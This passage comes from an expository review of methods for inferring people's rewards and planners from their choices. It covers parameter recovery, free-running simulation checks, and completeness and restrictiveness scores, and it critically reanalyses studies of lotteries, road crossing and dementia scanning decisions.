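Their experiments were fairly encouraging. In grid worlds and in Lunar Lander, a video game about landing a spacecraft, the error in the inferred reward shrank as the assumed planner approached the true one. One experiment used recordings of ten human players, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers knew the players' goal because they had placed the landing pad themselves, which is about as close as anyone can get to parameter recovery with real people. Even so, the behaviour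 they fitted came from a program trained to copy the players, and they improved the assumed planner by mixing in increasing amounts of that program, which investigators cannot do in practice.

### Learning the planner from data

If every assumption about the planner is risky, an investigator might try to learn the planner too. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tested this in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* by replacing the planner with a neural network that takes in a map and a reward and returns a policy. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem rules out learning the planner this way if the network is unrestricted, so Shah and colleagues added assumptions. All versions of their method assumed that the agent plans in the same way on similar maps. One version also learned the network from 7,000 maps with known rewards, and another started from a network that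 already planned well.

The simulated agents were either optimal or had one of five biases, and each came in a noisy and a noise-free form. To score an inferred reward, the researchers planned perfectly with it and measured the percentage of the available true reward that the plan earned. Averaged over all the agents, this was 67% when the inference assumed optimality, 80% when it assumed Boltzmann-rational noise, and between 85 and 90% when it used the learned planners.

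Learning the bias therefore helped, but the network planned poorly. The results for an optimal agent show how much harm this did and how misleading predictions can be.

| Planner used to infer the reward | True reward earned | Actions predicted on new maps |
|---|---|---|
| Exact planner | 98% | 26% |
| Network trained to plan optimally | 87% | 61% |
| Network trained on maps with known rewards | 87% | 62% |
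| Network and rewards learned together, starting from good planning | 89% | 64% |
| Network and rewards learned together from scratch | 3% | 72% |

The planner that best predicted actions recovered almost none of the reward, even though the researchers tested its predictions on maps with the walls moved. Its share of the true reward was 3% for all twelve kinds of agent, which suggests that the rewards it inferred had little to do with the agents' true rewards. The exact planner was best at recovering the reward but worst at predicting actions, partly because several actions are often equally good. Its share of the true reward fell to 9% when the agent was Boltzmann-rational.

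### Recovery when the model is false

Wilson and Collins warn that even successful recovery is a "best-case scenario", because the process the investigator assumes is the one that generated the data. *A tutorial on fitting joint models of M/EEG and behavior* similarly notes that recovery in models of brain activity and choice shows that the results are consistent with the model's assumptions, whether or not the model reflects reality.

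For example, an investigator could simulate hundreds of drivers who value the river view by different amounts, record 1,000 mornings for each, and recover the values closely. Applied to 1,000 of the habitual driver's mornings, the same method would estimate that the view is worth 8 minutes to her, give or take 0.3. That figure is meaningless, but the successful simulations would make it look trustworthy. Simulations could be similarly misleading about the dementia records to which Jarrett and colleagues also fitted their planner, because nobody knows the doctors' true parameters or whether they have any.

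Some tests of real people can still count against a model. In *The recoverability, reliability, and generalizability of reward processing parameters*, Pike, Board and colleagues (2026) gave 548 people five tasks that psychiatric researchers often use to study learning, effort and risk. Most parameters passed the recovery test easily and were fairly stable when 115 participants repeated the tasks two weeks later. If a learning rate measures something lasting about how a person learns, people with a high rate in one task should tend to have a high rate in another. But Pike and colleagues generally found no relation between parameters supposed to measure the same thing in different tasks. The exceptions were all measures of how consistently people chose the better option.

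## Laboratory experiments: running fitted models against people's choices

Nobody knows a real person's parameters, but an investigator can still run a fitted model through the same task and compare its choices with the person's. This *generative check* is a harder test than the usual measure of fit, which scores the model's prediction of each choice given everything the person had actually done before it.

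### Twelve mornings

Suppose roadworks block the short road for six mornings and then move to the long road. The driver can find out whether a road is blocked only by taking it. She takes the long road for nine mornings, sitting in queues on the last three, and then takes the short road for the next three.

There are two simple rival models of her choices. In the repetition model, she takes yesterday's road again with a fixed probability. In the reaction model, she stays with yesterday's road if it was clear and switches if it was blocked, also with a fixed probability. Psychologists call this rule *win-stay, lose-switch*.

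In *one-step prediction*, each model is given her real record up to yesterday and predicts which road she takes today. The repetition model is right on 10 of the 11 mornings after the first, and wrong only on the morning she switches. The reaction model is right on 9, because it wrongly predicts a switch on mornings eight and nine. The best-fitting probabilities of a correct prediction are therefore 10/11 and 9/11, and her record is about six times as probable under the repetition model.

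In *free-running simulation*, each model gets only the first morning, and after that its own choices become its history.

| | One-step predictions right | Chance of long road on morning 6, running alone | Chance of long road on morning 12, running alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver | – | 100% | 0% |
| Repetition model | 10 of 11 | 68% | 55% |
| Reaction model | 9 of 11 | 82% | 18% |

Suppose the repetition model wrongly chooses the blocked short road on morning four. In one-step prediction, the mistake affects only that morning's score, because the next prediction starts from the road she really took. When the model runs on its own earlier choices, it has a 91% probability of taking the blocked road again the next day. Its predicted probabilities drift towards 50% and would be the same if the roadworks had never moved. The reaction model makes more one-step errors but recovers from them,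 because a wrong choice always puts it on the blocked road.

A model that was exactly right after every possible history would also reproduce the person's behaviour when run freely, so one-step prediction and free running can disagree only when the model is wrong. One-step scores average the model's errors over the histories the person had, while free running shows its errors after histories the model generates.

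### Rejecting a model by simulating it

Palminteri, Wyart and Koechlin (2017), in *The Importance of Falsification in Computational Cognitive Modeling*, distinguish a model's predictive performance from its generative performance. Researchers usually choose between models with a score that rewards likelihood and penalises extra parameters. This score only ranks the models being compared, so the best of them may still be bad. Palminteri and colleagues propose adding an absolute test, in which the investigator picks a behavioural effect, simulates each model with its fitted parameters, and rejects any model that doesn't produce the effect, whatever its rank.

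Their demonstration resembles the twelve mornings. A simulated player chooses between two symbols, one of which pays 80% of the time and the other 20%, and after 15 choices the symbols swap. The player learns from its payouts with a learning rate of 0.1 and some noise in its estimates. A repetition model, which ignores payouts, fitted these choices better than a win-stay, lose-switch model. But when the researchers ran the repetition model alone to generate its own choices, it completely failed to follow the swap.

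They also describe an experiment by Jan Drugowitsch and colleagues in which people saw sequences of 2 to 16 tilted patterns and judged which of two categories each sequence came from. One model put random error in the final choice, and the other put it in the weighing of the evidence. Both had one parameter for the error, and the second predicted the choices better. Simulations showed that error in the final choice stays the same size however long the sequence is, whereas errors in weighing the evidence build up with every pattern. People's choices became more variable as the sequences grew longer, which the first model could not explain, so it could be rejected without first finding a perfect alternative.

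Palminteri and colleagues also recommend running simulations before the experiment, over a wide range of parameters, to confirm that at least one candidate model can produce the effect and at least one can't. In their survey of about 300 studies published in prominent journals since 2009, up to 82% of those with computational models reported no simulations. *Designing optimal behavioral experiments using machine learning* likewise recommends simulation at every stage, since it can reveal a faulty model before researchers recruit participants.

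A fitted model can also fail by learning a task better than the player it was fitted to. In an example from Wilson and Collins, a simulated player sees one of three pictures and presses one of three buttons. The first button is correct for two of the pictures, the third is correct for the other, and the second is never correct. One kind of player ignores the pictures and learns only which button is correct most often. A model that uses the pictures predicted this player's choices with higher likelihood than those of a player who did use them, because the choices of the player who ignored the pictures were less noisy. But when the model was run alone with the parameters fitted to the player who ignored the pictures, it learned the task much better than that player had.

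Palminteri and colleagues regard a rejection as definitive and an acceptance as provisional. That seems right for the exact model tested, but the result depends on which effect the investigator chose to test. In another of their simulations, a standard learning model reproduced the shift after the swap, while a model based only on recent choices did not. The second model still had the higher likelihood, because it captured how strongly each choice depended on the previous one and the learning model did not.

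A generative check also cannot detect that a model is saturated. A saturated model can match every one-step probability, so its simulated choices will match the agent's, no matter whose choices it is fitted to.

### People as investigators

Inverse decision modelling is closely related to a theory in psychology that ordinary people infer what others like by reversing a model of how they choose. Jern, Lucas and Kemp (2017), in *People learn other people's preferences through inverse decision-making*, tested this theory on 85 students, who each ranked 47 cards. For about half the students, each card showed some bags of sweets and the bag that somebody had picked, which always contained sweet X. They ranked the cards by how strongly each choice suggested a liking for X. For the other students, electric shocks replaced the sweets, and they ranked the cards by how well the chooser seemed to tolerate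 shock X.

The model adds up the values of the sweets in each bag, assumes that the chooser follows the exponential formula, and applies Bayes' rule. In a simplified version, each sweet is worth 1 or 2, with a 40% chance of 2.

| Choice | Chance that X is worth 2 |
|---|---|
| X, when A and B were also on offer | 56% |
| X, when only A was also on offer | 51% |
| X and A together, when only B was also on offer | 45% |
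| X and B together, when the other bag held X and A | 40% |

The last choice leaves the chance where it started, because the chooser would have got X either way.

The model's ranking had a correlation of 0.98 with the students' average ranking for sweets and 0.90 for shocks, with no parameters fitted to the rankings. A version that used only the probability of each choice if X were the favourite had a correlation of −0.51 for sweets. This version did not account for other reasons for a choice, such as there being only one bag.

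Jern and colleagues also built a rival model that weighs ten surface features, such as how many sweets the chooser gave up. They fitted its weights to some of the cards and tested it on others. Its average correlation was 0.77 for sweets and 0.69 for shocks. A version that penalized large weights reached 0.85 for sweets and 0.88 for shocks, nearly equalling the inverse model on shocks.

Students also differed in ways the averages do not show. For 21 of the 39 students whose shock rankings the researchers analysed, a single feature did better than the inverse model, though which feature did so varied between students. In an earlier analysis of the experiment, *Evaluating the inverse decision-making approach to preference learning*, Jern, Lucas and Kemp sorted the same 39 students into groups with similar rankings. Inverse models fitted two groups best, totalling 20 students. Feature-based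 models fitted another nine students better, and the remaining ten belonged to no group. The rankings also could not show which choice formula people attribute to others, since a formula based on normally distributed influences did almost exactly as well as the exponential one.

In a second experiment, 160 people online judged which of two choosers liked a sweet, X, more. For example, one chooser took X and A over two other bags of two sweets, while the other took X alone over two single sweets. By one older rule of thumb, the first chooser likes X more because they gave up more sweets; by another, the second does because they chose only X. The model predicts that the second chooser likes X more, and participants agreed. The model predicted the direction of the average judgement for all eight pairs, but the data were too noisy to test its predictions about the size of the differences.

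These scores compare a model with people's judgements about what someone else likes, so they concern the observer rather than the person observed. They don't involve held-out actions or free-running simulation. The choosers on the cards were imaginary, so there were no real preferences to check the judgements against.

### How far ahead people look

Jacob and colleagues tested their model of limited planning on human chess games. It predicted people's next moves at least as well as a model with an inferred temperature, and the inferred planning budgets were correlated with the players' skill. The first result measures one-step prediction from positions that people had actually reached. The second compares the budgets with a measure from outside the model, but that measure is not fully independent because players' skill shows in their moves.

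*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, November 2026) reports results from held-out actions, free-running simulation and questionnaires. The data came from 52 people crossing a simulated road and 47 overtaking cars on a simulated highway. The method infers a single reward and trains several policies on it. Each policy adds up the reward explicitly over a different number of steps (2, 3, 5 or 10 for the pedestrians) and estimates the value of the reward after that. The method then infers how much weight each policy gets in each situation, so the modelled person can look further ahead in some situations than in others.

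The researchers held out 8 of the 40 road layouts and 4 of the 22 traffic scenarios for testing. They compared their method with a standard adversarial method that plans over the whole future, behavioural cloning, and a simple rule based on the time left before a collision. The results for the pedestrians follow, with gaps between the simulation and the participant given in percentage points.

| Model | Next action right | Average gap in how often each action occurs | Average gap in successful crossings |
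|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial method | 54.9% | 6.6 | 28.0 |
| State-dependent foresight | 64.7% | 3.3 | 17.8 |
| Behavioural cloning | 68.9% | 2.4 | 19.0 |
| Time-to-collision rule | 48.5% | 2.8 | 51.4 |

How well a model appears to match people depends heavily on what is compared. When run on its own, the collision rule used each action about as often as people did, but its success rate differed from theirs by 51 points on average. Cloning predicted the next action best. The foresight model came slightly closer than cloning to people's rate of successful crossings, but the results of repeated training runs overlapped. On the highway, the foresight model predicted 71.8% of actions, compared with 62.9% for the standard method and 79.4% for cloning.

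Adding limited foresight therefore brought the inferred-reward model closer to people in both tests. The average gap in successful crossings was still large, at almost 18 points, though some of it may be due to chance because the test had only eight layouts.

The questionnaire results are weaker. Pedestrians whose inferred foresight varied more from place to place reported less anxiety (a correlation of −0.30), but the correlation shrank to −0.23 and lost statistical significance once the researchers controlled for task scores. They also measured how much each person's foresight changed near a vehicle. When they controlled for task scores, people who described themselves as more impulsive showed a larger change on the highway (a correlation of 0.42) and a smaller one on the crossing (−0.25, not significant).

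Kim, Jeong and colleagues explain the opposite signs by noting that foresight near a vehicle generally lengthened on the highway and shortened on the crossing, so impulsive people may change more in the usual direction. This is possible, but the highway measure was barely reproducible. When the researchers retrained the model from a different random start, agreement between the two sets of values was only 0.17 to 0.28. The correlation of 0.42 with this measure needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

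### People who learn during the task

Many experiments study how people learn, so behaviour changes from one choice to the next. The investigator can't pool repeated visits to the same situation, because each choice follows a history that may never recur. Zhu, Hoffmann and colleagues (2026), in *Fitting Reinforcement Learning Model to Behavioral Data under Bandits*, analyse this problem for *bandit* tasks, in which someone chooses repeatedly between slot machines. In their basic model, the value $x_t$ of each machine changes according to

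$$x_t=x_{t-1}+\alpha\,(\beta u_t-x_{t-1})$$

where $u_t$ is 1 if the person has just chosen that machine and it paid, and 0 otherwise. The learning rate is $\alpha$, and $\beta$ is the person's sensitivity to reward. The values then enter the exponential choice formula. Working backwards through the equation, a payout from $k$ choices earlier adds $\alpha\beta(1-\alpha)^k$ to the current value.

Suppose one player has $\alpha=0.5$ and $\beta=2$, and another has $\alpha=0.2$ and $\beta=5$. The latest payout adds 1 for both. The payout before that adds 0.5 for the first player and 0.8 for the second, and the one before that adds 0.25 and 0.64. The two players respond equally to the latest payout, so we can tell them apart only by how quickly the effect of older payouts fades.

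The average of the two patterns is 1, 0.65, 0.445, which no single learning rate can produce. The patterns the model allows therefore form a curved set, and the likelihood can have several peaks. A search that always moves uphill may stop at a lower peak. Wilson and Collins recommend starting the search from many points and keeping the best result, but nobody can say in advance how many starts are enough.

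Zhu and colleagues avoid this problem by allowing any pattern of weights in which older payouts never count for more than newer ones. This makes the problem *convex*, so all peaks are equally high. They tested the method on simulated players, with 1,000 runs of 200 choices for each version of the task. With two machines, it recovered the choice probabilities almost as well as the most accurate method, which draws samples from a posterior distribution. Overall, it took much less computing time than existing methods.

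The looser model's weights no longer correspond to one learning rate, so to get $\alpha$ and $\beta$, the investigator must find the fading pattern closest to the fitted weights. The function searched in that second step can again have several peaks. The accuracy scores also use the payouts that the simulated player received, so they measure one-step prediction.

Free running matters more for a learner, because its choices determine what it finds out. Even with the right parameters, a model that happens to try the worse machine early on will get different payouts than the person did and may learn at a different pace. A fair comparison therefore averages many simulated runs.

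### What the experimenter controls

An experimenter who has written the task can run any model through it without estimating how the environment works. She also sets the payouts, so she doesn't have to infer what the task rewards. But she can't be sure that participants want those payouts. Wilson and Collins note that some people just press buttons at random, especially when nothing depends on how well they do, and suggest including a model of random pressing to identify them.

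People may also have habits unrelated to what the experiment is studying. Wilson and Collins simulated players who learned normally but favoured the left or right machine. When they fitted a model without this bias, the estimates of learning rate and choice noise were poor. Adding a parameter for the bias made both much more accurate. With real participants, an investigator can add such a parameter and see whether the fit improves, but cannot check the new estimate against a known learning rate.

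However, the experimenter can change the task in a way that should alter one parameter but not the others. Kim, Jeong and colleagues suggest testing their measure of foresight by putting people under time pressure, which earlier research has linked to shallower planning. If the inferred number of steps didn't fall, it would be hard to justify calling it foresight. A fall would support the name, but it couldn't show that someone had looked five steps ahead rather than ten.

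## Measuring how much of the predictable behaviour a model captures

Whether 55% accuracy is good depends on how predictable the outcome is from the available data. Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019) point out in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories* that 55% would be a striking success for predicting share prices from past returns, but very weak for predicting the Earth's movement from the positions of the sun and planets. Past returns contain little information about future prices, so no model that relies on them can do much better. Accuracy alone doesn't separate the regularities a model misses from the variation that no model could predict from the same data.

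### Completeness

*Completeness* compares a model's error with two others:

$$\text{completeness}=\frac{E_{\text{naive}}-E_{\text{model}}}{E_{\text{naive}}-E_{\text{best}}}$$

$E_{\text{naive}}$ is the error of a crude rule, such as guessing at random. $E_{\text{model}}$ is the error of the fitted model on data held out from the fit. $E_{\text{best}}$ is the lowest error that any rule could achieve with the same recorded information. Researchers usually estimate $E_{\text{best}}$ by machine learning. When each situation recurs often, a *lookup table* is enough. It records how people responded to each situation in one part of the data and predicts the same response in the rest.

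Suppose an agent picks the better action 90% of the time in situation A and 60% in situation B, and a model fits a single rate of 75% to both. The average log loss is 0.693 for a coin toss, 0.562 for the model and 0.499 for the true rates. The model achieves 0.131 of a possible improvement of 0.194, so it is about 67% complete.

The score depends on how the investigator measures error. With squared error, the same model is 74% complete. If only the share of correct guesses counts, it is 100% complete, because the model and the best predictor both always predict the better action and are right 75% of the time.

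Jarrett and colleagues use "complete (generative) account" in a different sense. Even a planner that can only toss a coin provides such an account, but it scores 0% on this measure. A perfect lookup table scores 100%, although it contains no reward, belief or planner.

### Lotteries, games and invented coin tosses

Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues first applied the measure to gambles. In an earlier experiment, 179 students in Zurich had stated a *certainty equivalent* for each of 50 two-prize lotteries, which is the smallest sure payment they would prefer to the lottery. The naive rule predicts that the certainty equivalent equals the lottery's average payout. In *expected utility* theory, the value of money can rise more slowly as the amount grows. In *prospect theory*, people can also distort probabilities and treat gains and losses differently.

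| Prediction rule | Mean squared error | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| Average payout | 103.8 | 0% |
| Expected utility | 99.7 | 11% |
| Prospect theory | 67.4 | 95% |
| Lookup table | 65.6 | 100% |

Prospect theory's predictions typically miss by about 8 Swiss francs, and the lookup table does hardly any better. Students gave different answers to the same lottery, so any rule that uses only the lottery will mispredict many of them. Better predictions require information about the students. When the researchers sorted them into three groups by their answers to five of the lotteries, the lookup table's mean squared error fell to about 55, and prospect theory, fitted to each group, was again nearly complete.

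They also studied people's first moves in games where two players each choose one of three actions. Their model assumes that some players choose at random, some choose the best reply to a random opponent, and others choose the best reply to a mixture of these two types. The model predicted the wrong action 49% of the time in one set of 359 games and 44% of the time in another set of 161. Completeness was almost equal in the two sets, at 68% and 67%, because the lookup table's error was also lower in the second (34%, against 41% in the first). In a third set, one action was much better than the others against a random opponent, and completeness rose to 97%. An experimenter can therefore raise or lower a model's completeness by choosing different games.

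The scores were much lower for predicting random sequences that people made up. In *The Theory is Predictive, but is it Complete?*, Kleinberg, Liang and Mullainathan (2017) asked people online to repeatedly write down eight imaginary tosses of a fair coin, then predicted the eighth toss from the first seven. The theories they tested assume that people expect heads to be followed by tails more often than chance. These theories achieved roughly 15% of the possible improvement over guessing. In the 2019 analysis, two of them achieved 10% and 14%.

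People's invented coin tosses had a good deal of structure that the theories missed. After tails, heads, tails, people wrote heads 60% of the time. A table that used only the number of heads among the first seven tosses achieved 59% of the possible improvement. Kleinberg and colleagues also gave standard machine-learning programs features that earlier researchers had thought important, and the programs predicted almost as well as the full lookup table. Researchers had apparently identified roughly the right features but combined them badly. One of the theories was about as incomplete when applied to baseball umpires' calls and to games of rock-paper-scissors on Facebook.

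### Restrictiveness

A high score can also come from a model that would fit anyone's behaviour. Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge they couldn't tell whether prospect theory scored 95% because it describes people well or because it is flexible enough to reproduce most lookup tables. Given enough data, a saturated model reaches 100% whatever the agent does.

Fudenberg, Gao and Liang (2020), in *How Flexible is that Functional Form?*, address this by fitting the model to made-up behaviour. The investigator draws many behaviours $f$ at random from a set of conceivable ones, finds the closest that the model can come to each, and compares this distance with that of a naive rule:

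$$\text{restrictiveness}=\frac{\mathbb{E}_f\big[\min_\theta d(f_\theta,f)\big]}{\mathbb{E}_f\big[d(f_{\text{naive}},f)\big]}$$

Here $f_\theta$ is the model's prediction with parameters $\theta$, and $d$ measures the distance between two behaviours. Restrictiveness is 0 for a model that can fit everything and 1 for a model that contains the naive rule and never improves on it. The power of a revealed-preference test measures how many random shoppers fail it, whereas restrictiveness also reflects how far off the model's predictions are.

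If every pair of rates from 0 to 100% is equally likely and $d$ is squared distance, then for the agent with two situations, the single-rate model has a restrictiveness of 0.5 and a model with a separate rate for each situation has a restrictiveness of 0. The second model is 100% complete, but it would be for any agent. The single-rate model's 67% completeness is more informative because its completeness would be much lower for many agents.

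A model's restrictiveness depends on which behaviours count as conceivable. Fudenberg, Gao and Liang let the investigator exclude implausible ones, such as preferring less money to more. If the investigator considers only agents that pick the better action at least half the time, the single-rate model's restrictiveness falls from 0.5 to 0.125, because the agent's two rates are then closer together but on average no closer to the coin toss's rate of 0.5.

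Counting parameters is a poor substitute for this calculation. In later work by the same three economists, restrictiveness ranged from 0.28 to 0.92 across versions of prospect theory and a rival theory, and it differed widely between versions with the same number of parameters.

### Parameters from earlier studies

Completeness and restrictiveness both use the best-fitting parameters, but someone who knows a theory usually has some idea what its parameters should be. In *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories*, Einsiedler (2026) therefore treats a theory as a formula together with a probability distribution over its parameters. To score it, she draws parameters from that distribution, predicts the data without fitting, and averages the error over many draws.

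She based the distributions on published estimates and tested three theories on the 25 Zurich lotteries that offered only gains. Under the third theory, *disappointment aversion*, a person typically gives extra weight to the worse prize.

| Theory | Completeness when fitted | Completeness with published parameters | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prospect theory | 97% | 64% | 66% |
| Expected utility | 62% | 52% | 85% |
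| Disappointment aversion | 63% | 2% | 3% |

Expected utility keeps the largest share, but prospect theory still predicts best. The 2% figure for disappointment aversion is imprecise, with a standard error of 14 percentage points. The averaging also lowers a theory's completeness when earlier studies disagree about its parameters, even if their estimates are centred on the right values. In an extreme case, where Einsiedler drew prospect theory's parameters evenly from the whole range she allowed, its completeness was −50%, worse than the naive rule, although the average of those same predictions was 81% complete.

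Expected utility scores 62% here and only 11% in the 2019 study, partly because Einsiedler's naive rule is cruder. It predicts the midpoint between the two prizes and ignores their probabilities. If the naive rule predicted the average payout instead, expected utility would score 24% on her data.

The published parameters did worse on the 25 lotteries that involved losses. All three theories predicted these answers less accurately than the naive rule. Prospect theory was 98% complete when fitted, but −29% with the published parameters. The main reason was that the students were more cautious about the two largest lotteries than the formula allows with typical parameters.

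Einsiedler also extends restrictiveness to account for how narrowly the parameter distribution concentrates a theory's predictions. On her scale, which runs up to the most extreme rule possible, the formulas alone score 0.14 for prospect theory, 0.28 for disappointment aversion and 0.34 for expected utility. With the published parameters, the scores rise to 0.96, 0.96 and 0.88 respectively. Prospect theory has the most flexible formula of the three, but the parameters researchers expect rule out most of what it could fit.

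### Charging a model for its flexibility

Completeness and restrictiveness often disagree about which model is better, because the model that fits best is often also the most flexible. Cueva (2026), in *Theory as Data Compression*, combines fit and flexibility in a single score. A model that captures a pattern in the data makes it possible to record the data in a shorter code, and Cueva prefers the model with the shortest total length:

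$$L=-\log P_{\hat\theta(x)}(x)+\log\sum_u P_{\hat\theta(u)}(u)$$

The first term is small when the model, with its best-fitting parameters $\hat\theta(x)$, gives the observed data $x$ a high probability. The second term measures the model's *complexity*. To calculate it, the investigator refits the model to every data set $u$ that could have occurred and adds up the resulting probabilities.

Suppose the agent visits A once and B once, so there are four possible results. The saturated model, which has two rates, can be fitted to give any one of these results a probability of 1, so its complexity is $\log4$, or 1.39. Its perfect fit adds nothing to the code length, but the total of 1.39 is the same as for a coin-toss model, which means the saturated model hasn't compressed the data. The single-rate model can give a result a probability of 1 only when the agent does equally well in both situations,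 and 0.25 otherwise. Its complexity is $\log2.5$, or 0.92, so its code is shorter than the coin-toss model's if the agent picks the better action both times.

More data can justify the second rate. If the agent makes 100 choices in each situation and picks the better action 90 times in A and 60 times in B, the second rate improves the log-likelihood by 12.7 and adds only about 2.2 to the complexity. Cueva also defines a version of completeness as the share of the available compression that a model achieves. On that measure, the single-rate model scores about 60% and the two-rate model 87%. The two-rate model scores below 100% because the measure includes a penalty for its flexibility.

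Cueva tested the method on answers to 50 lotteries, simulated from two theories of choice. One theory makes the value of money nonlinear and the other distorts probabilities. Both have two parameters, but their complexities are 1.88 and 5.12 respectively. When the simpler theory had generated the data, two standard criteria that penalise the number of parameters identified it only 48% of the time. Cross-validation, which compares predictions on held-out data, identified it 68% of the time, and the compression score identified it 99% of the time. When the more flexible theory had generated the data, all four methods were right at least 99% of the time.

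Cueva fitted a range of models to each of the 179 Zurich students separately. A four-parameter version of prospect theory did best for 78 students under cross-validation, but for only 15 under the compression score. A model with a single parameter for how people distort probabilities had the best compression score for 86 students, more than any other model. Prospect theory's 95% completeness for the average answer is therefore weak evidence that modelling individual students requires all of its parameters.

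To use Cueva's penalty, the investigator has to decide which parameter values to allow. In models with continuous answers, the investigator also has to set a lower limit on the noise, because otherwise the complexity is infinite.

### A ceiling that moves

A score of 100% means nobody could predict better from the recorded features. If the records didn't show whether the agent was in A or B, the best possible prediction would be 75% every time, and the single-rate model would be 100% complete. Its completeness would drop to 67% once someone began recording the situation, although neither the agent nor the model had changed.

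The estimate of the best achievable error also depends on the amount of data. Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues rebuilt their lookup table for the invented coin tosses from smaller samples. With 10% of the data, the table did worse than guessing, so the completeness formula would have given a meaningless result. With 30%, its error was 0.2479, compared with 0.2441 with all the data. Measured against the 30% table, the better of the two theories would look 38% complete instead of 14%.

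Liang (2025) explains in *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* that lookup tables are unsuitable for most data from outside the laboratory because exact situations seldom repeat. Researchers instead use a more flexible program to approximate the best predictor. Several economic models look nearly complete by this standard, including one that predicts average cooperation rates in a repeated game. But if the flexible program has missed a pattern, the economic model's score is too high.

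A lookup table also can't predict behaviour in situations missing from its data. The 2019 study used the same lotteries and games for fitting and testing, so its scores don't show how well the theories would predict answers to new ones.

### From single choices to sequences

Researchers have mostly applied these measures to single choices. An inverse decision model generates whole trajectories, so scoring such a model requires several changes.

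The recorded features must include the agent's history. Consider a driver who strictly alternates between two roads. If the features leave out yesterday's road, the best prediction is right 50% of the time, and there is nothing for any model to capture. If they include it, every trip after the first is predictable, and a coin-toss model is 0% complete.

A lookup table soon becomes impractical as the history gets longer. Seven earlier coin tosses have 128 possible histories, and the experiment supplied about 170 strings for each. Twenty earlier choices between two options have more than a million, which is too many to collect enough data on each. The investigator then needs a program that can generalise from similar histories, such as a neural network, but it may miss some patterns in the behaviour.

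Log loss is the natural measure of error for sequences, because the losses for each choice, given the history, add up to the loss for the whole sequence. Squared errors don't add up this way. With log loss, the residual is the model's average loss minus the lowest achievable average loss. The investigator should also hold out whole trajectories or whole people, because neighbouring choices by one person are not independent.

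Even then, the score measures only one-step prediction. To score a generative check the same way, the investigator must have the naive rule and the best predictor generate behaviour on their own, as the model does, so that all three errors are on the same scale.

Measuring restrictiveness here requires made-up agents instead of made-up answers. A soft-optimal planner with an unrestricted reward has a restrictiveness of 0 if the made-up agents' policies depend only on the current state, but its restrictiveness can be higher if those policies also depend on earlier events that the state doesn't include.

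Some existing measures don't account for the links between a person's choices. One of Einsiedler's scores compares the spread of predicted answers with the spread of real ones, separately for each lottery. A model could score well while wrongly predicting that a student who is cautious about one lottery will be bold about the next.

Cueva's method can avoid this by treating a person's whole set of choices as one outcome. He reanalysed an experiment in which 96 people planned their moves in a *prisoner's dilemma*, a game where each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if they both cooperate. Each plan stated what the person would do when moving first, after the other player cooperated, and after the other player defected, so there were eight possible plans. A model of moral motivation allowed three of the eight, and 55% of people chose one of them, but the model described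 the data less efficiently than a rule that treats all eight plans as equally likely. Once Cueva allowed for random errors in people's choices, the model shortened the description by about 11%.

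## Records of real decisions in medicine, transport and markets

Hospitals, mapping services and bus depots record far more decisions than a laboratory could collect, but nobody set up those decisions to test a model. The investigator has to guess what people were trying to achieve, and the records may omit things those people saw.

### Brain scans for dementia

Jarrett and colleagues fitted their planner with three mental costs to six-monthly records of 1,737 patients in the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative, a long-running study. In the model, each patient has normal function, mild impairment or dementia. At every visit, the clinician sees the result of a cognitive test and decides whether to order an MRI scan, which measures the hippocampus, a part of the brain that shrinks in Alzheimer's disease. Jarrett and colleagues supplied the reward, which subtracts 1 for each scan and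 adds 2.5 once the clinician is more than 90% sure of the patient's state.

They estimated $\beta$, the penalty for relying on biased world models, for all patients and for three groups. They concluded that clinicians seemed much less optimistic about carriers of the ApoE4 gene variant and about women, and less optimistic still about patients over 75. But optimism is $1/\beta$, and zero is neutral, so huge differences in $\beta$ can be tiny differences in optimism. The last two columns below show how a clinician who would otherwise weight two world models equally would weight them when an action is worth 1 or 10 more under one of them. A neutral clinician would stay at 50%.

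| Patients | Fitted β | Optimism (1/β) | Weight on the better model, gap of 1 | Weight on the better model, gap of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 3.86 | 0.26 | 56.4% | 93.0% |
| ApoE4 carriers | 601.74 | 0.0017 | 50.04% | 50.4% |
| Women | 920.70 | 0.0011 | 50.03% | 50.3% |
| Over 75 | 2,265.30 | 0.0004 | 50.01% | 50.1% |

Clinicians with any of the last three values would behave almost identically, so the ranking of the three groups means very little. The ranking could easily come from the fitting procedure, which explores $\log\beta$ in random steps with a standard deviation of 0.1. Where the data don't constrain $\beta$, it typically takes about 180 such steps to drift from 602 to 2,265, and the procedure took 10,000.

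Jarrett and colleagues give no error bars for the four numbers, so the gap between 3.86 and the other values may not be real. They also give no estimates for men, younger patients or people without the gene variant, which a claim about women, older patients or carriers needs for comparison.

The word "optimism" can also mislead. An optimistic clinician in this planner favours world models in which her actions lead to high reward, and the reward is for certainty, whether the news is good or bad. Jarrett and colleagues observe that the pattern agrees with medical knowledge about who is at risk, but being less optimistic in this sense doesn't mean expecting more dementia. One of van der Schaar's slides calls clinicians "overly pessimistic", although all four values lie on the optimistic side of neutral.

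The MRI scans may not reflect clinicians' judgement, because the study's protocol schedules them at set visits. A visit without a scan may be one for which the protocol required none. Fitting a planner that does not account for this schedule will still produce a value for optimism.

Jarrett and colleagues tested the fit by predicting held-out decisions. They first dropped patients without a cognitive test result and cut each record at the first skipped visit, which left 1,626 patients with a median of three consecutive visits. The planner had a calibration error of 0.16, compared with 0.17 to 0.19 for three programs trained only to imitate and 0.23 to 0.24 for two that inferred a reward. On a score for how well a model identifies the less obvious cases (higher is better), the planner got 0.77 and the others got 0.78 to 0.81, a difference well within the error.

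The comparison doesn't include a naive rule, such as predicting the same chance of a scan at every visit, so readers can't calculate the planner's completeness from it. It also pools all patients, so it doesn't test the separate fits for women, carriers and older patients.

Jarrett and colleagues suggest using the model to audit individual decisions. They trace the beliefs a clinician would have held at each visit and point to one patient who could apparently have been diagnosed much earlier. That conclusion holds only if the clinician knew nothing beyond what the records contain.

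### What the doctor saw

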